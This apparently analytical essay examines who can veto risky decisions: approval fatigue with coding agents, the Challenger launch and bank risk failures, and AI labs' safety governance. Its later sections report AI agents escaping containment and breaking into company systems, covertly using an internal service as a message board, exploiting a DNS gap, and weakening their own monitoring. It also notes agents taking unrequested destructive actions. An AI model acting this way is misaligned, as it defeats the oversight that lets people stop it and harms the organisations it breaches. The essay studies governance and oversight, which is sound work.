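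An approval rate of 97% could mean that nearly all requests are safe, or that people have stopped reading them. Suppose one request in 200 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of requests, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. That difference is too small to detect when people also reject requests for other reasons, such as preferring a different approach. Anthropic notes that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Users may read plans more closely than other requests, or they may reject more plans because they disagree with the design.

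People may approve a request because it is safe or because they aren't paying attention, and to tell which, researchers need requests they already know to be dangerous. In a test Anthropic paid for, a research vendor gave 1,053 professional testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The later commands were no harder to recognize, so the decline looks like fatigue, unless careless testers were more likely to reach 50 requests.

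The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so real developers may do better. Anthropic was also arguing for a replacement, *auto mode*, in which a separate AI model judges each risky action. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The results also show that a second approval can add little. Of the 116 commands that auto mode let through, the testers caught 6. If the testers' errors had been independent of the model's, as in Sah and Stiglitz's calculation, they would have caught about 16.

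Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval, the agent took an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was as harmful as deleting production data. The figure for auto mode was 2.4%. This is consistent with the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

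Developers' own answers also suggest inattention. Wu and colleagues found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were almost as likely to often approve actions without close review (61%) as the others (67%). More security training seems unlikely to fix this, because 70% of developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how much each person used agents.

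Clearer approval requests might make user review more effective. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a script called "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected the exact lines an agent had changed were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them.

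Agent makers may already have data that could help show whether people read requests before approving them. People who do should take longer over long commands than short ones and reject risky requests more often than harmless ones. An expert could also review a random sample of approved actions and count how many the user should have refused. Even then, a hurried approval may have more to do with the deadline than with the person, since *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

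### Limits that software enforces

A company can also set an agent's limits once and have software enforce them. DORA recommended such limits for human developers in 2019. Its example was a check that blocks any change raising computing costs above a threshold, even if a peer has approved it. Replit's separate databases work the same way. The agent cannot reach live data, so it cannot delete that data even when a tired user is not paying attention.

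Auto mode is a less certain limit because an AI model decides each time. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026 but still recommends that people review high-stakes production changes themselves. OpenAI has a similar reviewing agent, which refused 7 of the 720 requests in the company's sample and approved the rest.

With either kind of limit, the veto moves to whoever sets the limits and grants exceptions. The agent's maker chooses the defaults, but a customer's administrator can change them. Anthropic describes one customer, Garner Health, that made auto mode the default for all 550 employees through one central setting. Whoever controls that setting has far more influence over what agents do there than any employee clicking "approve". Administrators can also block certain actions even when an employee asks for them, which comes closest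 to a real veto. The CISO could choose which actions to block, but at many companies whichever engineer maintains the developer tools may do it.

Exceptions can undo these limits. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command that begins with the word "python", which permits almost anything. One had permanently approved a command that starts the agent with no restrictions. Customers loosen the limits too. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users in general had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Developers who can write their own exceptions can veto what the agent does, but the limits don't let anyone else overrule those developers.

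Some Replit customers wanted an exception too. In a forum thread, *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, one asked how to return to a single database, and another suggested connecting the live application to the development database. If that works, customers can override Replit's default, which may be reasonable when the data are their own. The retailer should be stricter. If a database administrator outside the sales department holds the password to live orders, a developer who wants a coding agent to change them has to ask the administrator, who can refuse or grant access for an hour. The retailer would also need to record those exceptions. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did, so many companies probably could not tell how often exceptions had let agents into live systems.

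## Official inquiries into overruled risk and safety staff

Companies may keep poor records of the exceptions they grant, but after a disaster investigators can read the emails and question the people who wrote them. They did so after the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a trading loss at JPMorgan in 2012 and two failures at the Swiss bank Credit Suisse in 2021. None of these cases involved AI agents, but they include five ways of getting past an objection that could all happen to a CISO who refuses the retailer's refund agent:

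- A superior reverses the refusal, as when the chief executive orders the agent's release.
- The burden of proof shifts. Sales no longer has to show that the agent is safe, and the CISO has to show that it will fail.
- The reviewers run out of time, because sales submits the agent three days before the holiday season.
- A temporary exception becomes permanent. The agent gets two weeks without a payout cap and still has none in June.
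- The team takes the question to someone else, or picks an easier test.

### Reversal by a superior

The simplest case is a loan to the financier Lex Greensill. His companies paid suppliers' invoices early and collected the money from buyers later, and Credit Suisse offered its clients four funds that bought these claims. Before a planned stock market listing, Greensill asked the bank for a bridging loan. According to FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, the responsible risk manager saw several risks in Greensill's business model and recommended refusing the loan, but a senior manager overruled him. In March 2021 the bank closed the funds, in which clients had invested about $10 billion.

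The risk manager could only recommend, so he had less power than the mortgage risk managers in Berg's study, who made the final decision. If he had been able to block the loan, the bank might have looked sooner at the weaknesses he saw in the business that supplied the funds. Blocking the loan would not have protected the clients directly, because their money was in those funds.

FINMA concluded that the bank had seriously breached its duty to identify, limit and monitor risks. It ordered the bank to review its 500 or so most important client relationships at executive board level, and to record the responsibilities of its roughly 600 highest-ranking managers. Both orders make it clearer who is responsible for a loss, but neither lets a risk manager block a loan. FINMA can also ban individuals from senior posts for up to five years, but only if it proves that the person's own breach of duty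 led to the violation. A manager who overrules an objection in writing is therefore probably easier to punish than one who lets it lapse over several meetings.

The Challenger decision was less direct, because the people who reversed the refusal were also the ones entitled to refuse. Two solid-fuel boosters helped lift the shuttle, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments against hot gas. Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had to certify in writing that they were ready before three levels of managers at NASA, the US space agency, reviewed the launch. The certification requirement gave Thiokol a veto in practice. The 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident includes testimony from George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, that he would not have recommended a launch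 over the contractor's objections.

On January 27, the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and hot gas had blown past the first of the two rings in a joint, leaving soot behind it. Roger Boisjoly and other Thiokol engineers feared that colder, harder rubber would seal too slowly. On a conference call that evening, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA not to launch below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster program and signed its certifications, said he could not recommend a launch either.

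NASA's managers objected. Hardy said he was appalled. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights under the existing rules. He also said the shuttle might not be able to fly until April. Thiokol asked for a five-minute break from the call, which lasted about thirty minutes. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision without polling the engineers, and Kilminster returned to the call to recommend launching. Challenger broke apart the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

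Lund and Kilminster had the veto, and they used it and then withdrew it in the same evening. The engineers could only advise. Boisjoly accepted this, and testified that he would never take away managers' right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves.

Witnesses disagreed about how much pressure NASA had applied. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Presidential Commission that NASA had directed Thiokol to reassess its data. Mulloy denied this and said Thiokol had asked for the break. Mason said NASA's remarks made little difference to him. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed themselves at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer." A vendor's engineers could be overruled for the same reason if they doubted that an AI agent was ready for a large client.

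### The burden of proof

A readiness review normally requires the contractor to show that its hardware is safe to fly. Lund told the commission that on this call Thiokol had instead tried to prove that the booster would not work, and could not do so with certainty. In the past he had always had to defend Thiokol's readiness to fly, and he realized only days later that this had been reversed.

The evidence was too weak to prove either side's case. Gas had also blown past a ring on a flight at 75°F, so cold could not be the only cause. Boisjoly had inspected the hardware from both flights and thought the damage from the colder one was much worse, but when NASA asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. Mulloy relied partly on two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, but in a test device, not a real joint. The coldest full motor test he knew of was at 40°F. Whether these data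 were enough to stop the launch depended on whether Thiokol had to prove that the joint was safe at 26°F or the engineers had to prove that it would fail.

Asking for proof of failure was also a mistake. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that five of the joints had held, so a proof that they would all fail would have been false. Boisjoly's claim was that the cold had taken the joint outside the range where its behavior was known.

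A security analyst can be right to refuse an agent that will probably work. Suppose a refund agent is worth $100,000 if it works, but the analyst sees a 30% chance of a $400,000 fraud. The expected loss of $120,000 exceeds the expected gain of $70,000, so the company should refuse the agent, even though it would work seven times out of ten and the analyst could never prove that the fraud was coming.

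Putting the burden of proof on the proposer also has a drawback, since nobody can prove that an agent is completely safe. Mulloy's complaint about new rules on the eve of a launch was procedurally reasonable. The retailer could address it by writing down in advance what evidence is enough, so that neither side could change the standard just before deployment. For example, it could require a cap on total payouts and a passed fraud test.

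### Too little time

Thiokol's engineers met to discuss the forecast at about 2:30 that afternoon, and Lund said they were still making some charts while sending others to NASA. Boisjoly had been trying since October to get measurements of how quickly cold rubber springs back, and a few more weeks might have given him the numbers NASA asked for. The reversed burden of proof made the shortage of time more harmful, since Thiokol could not refuse simply because the data were missing.

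JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on derivatives trades in its chief investment office. In January of that year, the bank had approved a new model for measuring the office's trading risk. The 2011 guidance on model risk was already in force, but deadline pressure affected the bank's review of the model. The new model showed less risk than the old one, and the bank later withdrew it.

A lower risk measurement can have the same effect as a higher limit. In a hypothetical case, a trading desk has a risk limit of $100 million, and a new model cuts its measured risk from $120 million to $60 million. The desk is now well inside its limit without having sold anything, and nobody has had to overrule a risk manager or sign an exception. Whoever approves the model therefore holds part of the veto over the trades, and a rushed review weakens that veto.

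JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) described the judgment, execution and escalation of the bank's chief investment office (CIO) in the first quarter as poor, and found that the level of scrutiny had not kept up. But the bank was investigating itself. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, noted that the task force's final report described its views of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, as consistent with the conclusions Dimon had already reached about himself. An internal inquiry can be reliable about what happened to a model and still be too lenient toward the chief executive.

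### Exceptions that become permanent

NASA had a formal way to block launches because of the O-rings. In July 1985, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on later flights after inspectors found that the first seal in another booster joint had failed on a recent flight and that the second was damaged. He then waived the constraint himself six times in a row. Neither Jesse Moore, who headed NASA's spaceflight program, nor Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, knew about the constraint or the waivers when they reviewed Challenger's readiness.

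If one person can lift a block alone, no one else has a veto. In its chapter on the history of the joint, the Presidential Commission says that NASA and Thiokol managers first failed to recognize the problem, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. The commission found no system that required every level of management to consider waivers. Mulloy's project also did not classify O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it never entered the log that would have brought each case to Aldrich's office.

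Credit Suisse went through a similar process with limits instead of waivers. Its client Archegos, which managed the investor Bill Hwang's fortune, used swaps to bet heavily on a few shares. In these swaps, the bank pays the client if a share rises and the client pays the bank if it falls. The client puts down a deposit, called margin, in case it cannot pay. In 2019, Archegos asked for better terms and the bank cut its margin on swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The deposit was also fixed in dollars, so if a $100 position doubled in value, the $7.50 deposit covered less than 4% of it. When the shares fell sharply in March 2021, Archegos defaulted and the bank lost about $5.5 billion.

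Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of directors, draws on more than 80 interviews. It describes two limits that the bank's credit risk staff, part of its second line, had set for Archegos. One was a $20 million cap on potential exposure, an estimate of what the bank might lose if Archegos defaulted. By August 2020 that estimate was just under $530 million. The other was a $250 million cap on the loss in a simulated market shock. That loss reached $828 million in July 2020, and Archegos then stayed over this limit almost every week until it defaulted.

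Breaching a limit led to discussions but did not stop the trading. This was partly because both the business and the risk staff had come to distrust the potential exposure figures for every client after the bank changed its calculation method in January 2020. Their distrust was a sensible reason to fix the measure or use another in the meantime, but the simulated losses were also far over their limit.

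In a review in early 2021, the risk staff lowered Archegos's credit rating to a level that, under the bank's guidance, allowed a potential exposure of at most $10 million. The same review recommended raising the limit from $20 million to $50 million, and the investment bank's chief risk officer signed the exception. The risk staff also doubled the limit for simulated losses to $500 million. The risk function approved these exceptions itself, so on paper nobody had overridden it.

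The bank felt able to wait partly because it had strong contractual rights. It could end the swaps on any day and demand more margin on three days' notice, and the risk staff cited such rights when they supported a temporary exception. The report calls these protections illusory because the business seems never to have intended to use them, for fear of alienating the client. A company could make the same mistake with an AI agent if it relaxed the agent's limits because somebody can always switch it off, when in practice nobody would do so on a busy day.

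### A different approver, or an easier test

At the end of August 2020, the risk staff insisted that Archegos not add to its large positions at the existing margin. The business proposed judging the client by a milder simulation, called "Bad Week", instead of the usual "Severe Equity Crash". It argued that Archegos held shares in large companies that were easy to sell and that the bank could end the swaps on any day. The risk staff agreed. The simulated loss under "Bad Week" was still nearly twice the limit.

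That autumn, the bank moved Archegos's swaps from one of its British companies to another that allowed higher simulated losses. The move was part of a wider plan to wind down the first company, so it was probably not meant to escape the limit. During the move, the business and the credit risk staff twice asked for a temporary increase in the first company's limit. A senior risk officer in Britain approved the increase without comment. As soon as the move was complete, Archegos exceeded the second company's higher threshold too.

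The people who questioned the arrangement had little authority. In September 2020 the credit risk analyst covering Archegos warned his supervisor about the unit that set the client's margin, a separate risk team inside the business. He wrote that the unit was understaffed, that "the team is run by a salesperson", and that too few people were left who would push back. The unit's new head had previously handled Archegos in a sales role. The supervisor agreed with the analyst, and when they followed up, the unit told them it was making progress.

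In February 2021 the credit risk staff proposed demanding another $1 billion in margin from Archegos. The business refused, saying this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." It asked for $750 million and got $500 million, mostly money that Archegos already had at the bank. Around the same time, software engineers told the head of the business's risk unit that the rules already in force for Archegos's other account would require $3 billion more. Investigators found no evidence that he passed this figure on to the second line. Instead, he had an analyst draft gentler rules that would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal.

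In those weeks the bank introduced one real check, a rule that staff could not pay Archegos unless both the business and the risk function explicitly approved. Between March 11 and 19, Archegos asked for $2.4 billion of its excess margin, and both approved all of it. The bank may have had weak legal grounds for keeping money that the client was entitled to withdraw. But in Sah and Stiglitz's terms, two reviewers who share the same reasoning are little better than one, and by then the risk staff had largely adopted the business's arguments.

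Some smaller refusals were not overruled. In the autumn of 2020, the swap desk repeatedly declined to trade certain shares with Archegos at the existing margin. This limited new trades but did not affect the positions the bank already had.

The report finds no fraud by the bank's staff and says the risk systems worked well enough to identify the danger. It blames the business first, but also senior risk staff who did not back their junior colleagues or set deadlines. Its recommendations include the phrase "treat limits as limits". It also concludes that nobody had told the board, and the directors' committee that commissioned the report had an interest in that finding. A later report by the regulator, FINMA's *Archegos* (2023), is just as severe, saying that the bank seriously and systematically violated financial market law and announcing proceedings against a former manager.

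Credit Suisse referred difficult questions about Greensill to people who had a reason to give reassuring answers. FINMA, the Swiss regulator, found that the employees responsible for the client relationship handled warnings about it. The bank also questioned Lex Greensill himself and relied on his answers, and as a result some of its statements to FINMA were false or too positive.

At NASA, the dispute never reached the people who could have decided differently. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, testified that he had decided not to take Thiokol's concerns to the next level. At about 11:30 that night, he and Mulloy phoned Aldrich. Mulloy told Aldrich that bad weather might delay the booster recovery ships, but did not mention the argument about the O-rings that had ended minutes earlier, in which an engineering vice president had advised against launching. Mulloy considered the issue resolved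 and a matter for his own level. At five in the morning, he and Reinartz told the director of Marshall that some people at Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that everyone now agreed.

McDonald kept objecting after the call. He also raised the ice on the launch pad and the weather at sea, and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. NASA's managers told him that these issues were not his concern and that they would pass his points on as advice. The launch director later testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if he and his colleagues had known. He said this in hindsight, but the commission also thought it highly unlikely that fully informed managers would have launched that day.

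For the refund agent, the CISO needs a way to reach the chief executive without going through the head of sales or the CIO. It would also help if the chief executive read the CISO's own written objection, since each person who summarizes it may soften it.

### Overrides that ended well

Inquiries follow disasters, so they mostly record overrides that ended badly. The six waivers before Challenger are a rare exception, because the commission recorded them even though all six flights returned safely. Six successes are weak evidence of safety, since even with a 10% chance of disaster on each flight, all six would return safely 53% of the time. Someone studying those flights just before Challenger's launch might still have concluded that the waived constraint was too strict.

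Credit Suisse had also been lenient with Archegos before without harm, which made the next exception easier to grant. From 2017, the bank excused Archegos from extra margin in one account as long as its combined bets did not lean too far in one direction. When Archegos exceeded that limit, the bank gave it time to get back under it, once as long as five months, and it generally did. At a committee meeting in September 2020, the head of the business's risk unit pointed out that Archegos had never missed a demand for margin.

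Mistaken refusals are even harder to find, because the project that might have succeeded never happens. NASA called off a launch of Challenger on January 27 because of crosswinds, which moved the launch to the freezing morning of the 28th. Had the shuttle flown safely that day, nobody would have asked whether the refusal was necessary. The wind may well have been a good reason to wait, but the delay shows that refusing can also carry risks.

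Investigators also already know the outcome when they start looking for objections. In a large organization, someone has doubts about many decisions. Suppose 1% of all decisions end in disaster, and staff object before 90% of the disasters and 30% of the decisions that turn out well. An objection then raises the chance of disaster from 1% to about 3%. Refusing every project that draws an objection would be worthwhile only if the loss from a disaster were more than 33 times the gain from a success. That is true of a shuttle launch but not of an agent that drafts meeting notes.

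The Archegos collapse allows a small comparison between investment banks. Several had large losses, and Credit Suisse's was the biggest, according to FINMA. They dealt with the same client and faced the same falling shares, so the differences must come from how much each bank had lent, what margin it held and how quickly it sold. Risk staff with more power could explain some of that, but so could luck or a smaller relationship with the client. A bank that had turned Archegos away in 2019 would have lost nothing in the collapse, so it would have had no reason to commission a report on who made that decision.

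## Who decides at the companies that build AI

The companies that build AI models usually use their strongest agents on their own systems before selling them, so their rules on who may stop a model cover their own deployments as well as their products. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the leading laboratories largely set their own rules for managing the most serious risks.

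### Who recommends, who decides and who can reverse it

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs before deployment. OpenAI's top managers can accept or reject the recommendation, so the group has no veto. The board can reverse the managers' decision, and its Safety and Security Committee oversees the process. The committee can also halt a release that the company's risk thresholds would allow, under terms OpenAI agreed with Delaware's attorney general in October 2025.

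The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the committee in 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* notes that the framework does not name the members of the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot easily judge how independent they are.

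At Anthropic, the chief executive decides on deployment together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy. If both must agree, the officer can veto a deployment. But in October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, so the same person had to advance the research and judge whether it was safe.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on July 8, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it is going ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of an earlier version from the same year, says that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve any decision based partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger Anthropic's model adds to what competitors' models already cause. The Trust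 is a separate body that can elect a majority of the directors.

If rivals already sell agents that can break into poorly protected computers, Anthropic might release a similar agent even if it thinks the total danger is too high, on the grounds that one more adds little danger. Competitive pressure makes that argument especially tempting, so it is sensible to require approval from people outside management when a release relies on it.

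Google (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, that approves model releases, and other forums that review the applications built on those models. It says a council of senior managers and directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company, complements the forums, but does not state that the council can reverse their decisions. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gained a section on governance in April, but *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls that section thin and says the framework still depends on internal judgment. In September 2025, Google announced that it would extend some safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company.

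METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve policies, including Microsoft's. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At Microsoft, staff send their assessment of a model, with a recommendation, to the executives responsible for AI governance, who make the final decision or delegate it. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

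| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision | Use by the company's own staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Top managers | The board; its safety committee can halt a release | A safety review comes first |
| Anthropic | Teams that assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in special cases the board and the trust must approve beforehand | Risk Reports explain decisions to continue development |
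| Google DeepMind | No separate adviser named | Launch Review forum | No one named | Some reviews cover large-scale internal use |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The board oversees, with no specific power to reverse | The promise to pause covers development |

At OpenAI and Microsoft, safety staff advise and executives decide. This may be reasonable, since Dewatripont and Tirole's argument favors giving the last word to someone who answers for both safety and revenue. But an executive racing competitors may care more about a three-month lead than about a harm that might never happen, so oversight of that executive matters a great deal.

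On paper, OpenAI has the clearest check of this kind. Its weakness, as in Aghion and Tirole's model, is that outside directors get most of their information from the company. The members of the Safety Advisory Group work for the managers whose decision the committee might reverse. If the directors never hear that the group objected, they have no reason to ask for a halt.

### Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India

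Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to review major releases of OpenAI's models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval.

Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported the episode in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (2024). Microsoft at first denied that the Indian tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that a small test had included results from an early version of what became GPT-4, and that the joint board had not reviewed the test beforehand.

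According to Keach Hagey's *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* (2025), OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee stopped one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Hagey also reports that Altman told the directors the joint board had approved three contested changes to GPT-4. When one director asked for the paperwork, it showed approval for only one of the changes.

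The joint board had a formal right to refuse, but Microsoft already had the model and the search engine, so it could start the test without asking. The board apparently had nothing it could withhold, the way the retailer's identity team can withhold credentials. OpenAI could have withheld each new model until the board had signed, but that would have been difficult with a partner that also ran its data centers.

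There is no sign that this small test hurt anyone, and reviewers might well have approved it. The more serious problem was that the directors who were supposed to oversee safety did not know someone had skipped the review, so they could not have acted on a more dangerous test either.

### The halts of 2026

A review before release also comes too late for some of the newest risks. In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking skills, an OpenAI research model got around the controls meant to keep it off the internet. It broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so no release review would have covered it.

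日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes how the agents wrote files to an internal service for software packages and used them as a message board. The service became unstable and failed on July 4, and staff began to treat the problem as a security incident the next day. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Without that monitoring, anyone with the right to stop the model would first have had to find out what it was doing.

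OpenAI then reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. The company had also found early evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in its framework. Some research remained paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring needed roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored.

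The August slowdown had real drawbacks for OpenAI, so someone there clearly had the authority to order it. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* notes that OpenAI had not said who made the decision. In July the company had split up that team and divided its work among senior staff in other teams, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. The slowdown suggests that a company can stop without a dedicated team, but it doesn't show that the company will notice the next danger as reliably without one, particularly if the danger falls between two owners' areas.

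The August document also provides for a pause that executives don't have to initiate. If the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Anyone who wants to continue therefore has to show that the alert is wrong, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to show that launching Challenger was unsafe.

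An early test came on September 20, when an agent working on a training task that involved searching found a gap in the system that translates internet names into addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began to check three minutes later. The job stopped after two and a half hours. If the alert had the highest priority and staff had no good reason in the meantime to think it was false, that was about two hours longer than the August rule allowed. According to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the kill switch failed, which would explain at least part of the delay.

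OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. The start date is slightly puzzling because Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company decided on the halt hours after a disclosure on September 25. The disclosure was that OpenAI agents had behaved in unexpected ways on federal websites during the summer. Perhaps the company first stopped the affected work and later widened the halt, or counted the halt from the incident that led to it.

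Condon and 日本時事新聞 both attribute the halt to the company, without naming anyone who ordered it. McKee's test of whether anyone can say no requires a name, a date and a number. The public record of the September halt includes two dates and a duration, which is more than most organizations can offer, but no name. The order could have come from Altman, from Pachocki, from the board's committee or from an engineer whose decision the others supported, and these would be very different kinds of veto. If Altman ordered it, the halt is little evidence of what would happen when he wants to continue and the safety staff do not.

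### A veto for the head of safety

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated September 28, during the halt, argues that structured safety documentation should be required before the most advanced reinforcement learning runs continue. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. Several senior managers should review the documentation, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report. The reviewers would include a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

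The September guidelines would give the head of safety more power over training than the Safety Advisory Group has over release. Managers can reject the group's advice under the *Preparedness Framework*, but one refusal from the head of safety would be enough to block training, unless someone more senior could overrule it.

The value of a third veto depends on the size of the possible loss. With the approval rates from the earlier example, three independent reviewers would pass 73% of sound proposals and 2.7% of harmful ones, compared with 81% and 9% for two reviewers. If 80% of proposals are sound, the third reviewer is worth adding once a harmful run costs more than about 5.1 times what a sound one earns. A run that ends with a break-in at another company could easily cost that much.

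The three managers would not be fully independent, though. Two of them lead research and probably want the run to continue, and all three may rely on the same test results. Most of the protection would then come from the head of safety, so that person's pay and job security matter more than the number of signatures.

The guidelines also partly address the researchers' incentives. The senior managers responsible for a training run should answer for its safety case and any incident response, and how well they do so should count in their performance reviews. This gives the risk owner a reason to care about the risk, as Fama and Jensen would advise. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the affected run should pause automatically. OpenAI had begun to implement the guidelines and expected to change them.

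### Reviews before staff use and before release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

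In the first of the two moves, the company takes a model out of its isolated environment and gives it to staff for real work. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and the company's internal Slack messages, source code and systems. OpenAI calls this a large change in risk. An agent with that access could alter the tools researchers use to watch it. In two cases OpenAI described in October 2026, its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken monitoring.

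Before staff get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether its behavior is easy to monitor. It tests for particular failures, such as bypassing security limits, and replays records of earlier coding work to see how the model would act. Lehane had already described a mandatory evaluation of this kind before wider internal use of Astra. Before release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and has outsiders test the most capable models. Staff also review alerts from monitoring during internal use, which were not available for the first review.

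The older written rules cover this middle stage less completely. The *Preparedness Framework* mostly concerns deployment, but it also requires safeguards during development for models that reach its "Critical" level. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, addresses legal requirements such as the EU AI Act and covers external deployment and some internal use. A company that reviewed models only before release could let its own staff use an unreviewed agent for months.

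OpenAI also rebuilt its system for stopping models. The new central system, Control Room, can end a research job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It works where the model runs, so it does not depend on researchers building a stop function into their experiments. If Control Room fails, the most advanced models in research stop producing output. US federal systems have a similar default, since they cannot start without a signature.

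The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order. In September, people were looking at the problem within 18 minutes of its start, and most of the delay came afterward. If they spent that time trying to make a broken switch work, Control Room fixes that. If they spent it deciding whether the alert justified stopping an expensive run, a faster switch would have helped little, and clear permission for the person on duty to stop the run first and explain later would have helped more.

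### METR's review of Anthropic

An outsider can examine a company's safety argument without having any power over its models. Anthropic's policy has rules for external reviews, including how to choose reviewers and what access to give them. METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on October 20, 2026, is a good test of how much such a review can achieve.

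Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims the company did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that this was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. This matters for later decisions because limited capability becomes a weaker reason as models become more capable.

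METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's access was valuable because readers of the public report could not have learned this.

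METR had the competence that the bank regulators' standard for effective challenge requires, and it did not gain from a favorable result in the way Anthropic's executives do. It depends on Anthropic for access, which could make a reviewer more lenient, though this review was critical. Influence is the condition most in doubt, because Anthropic could have kept every model running even if METR had concluded that the risk was high. Publishing the criticism can embarrass the company and give its board a reason to ask questions. The best evidence of influence would be a specific change to Anthropic's monitoring or its next Risk Report that addresses one of METR's complaints.

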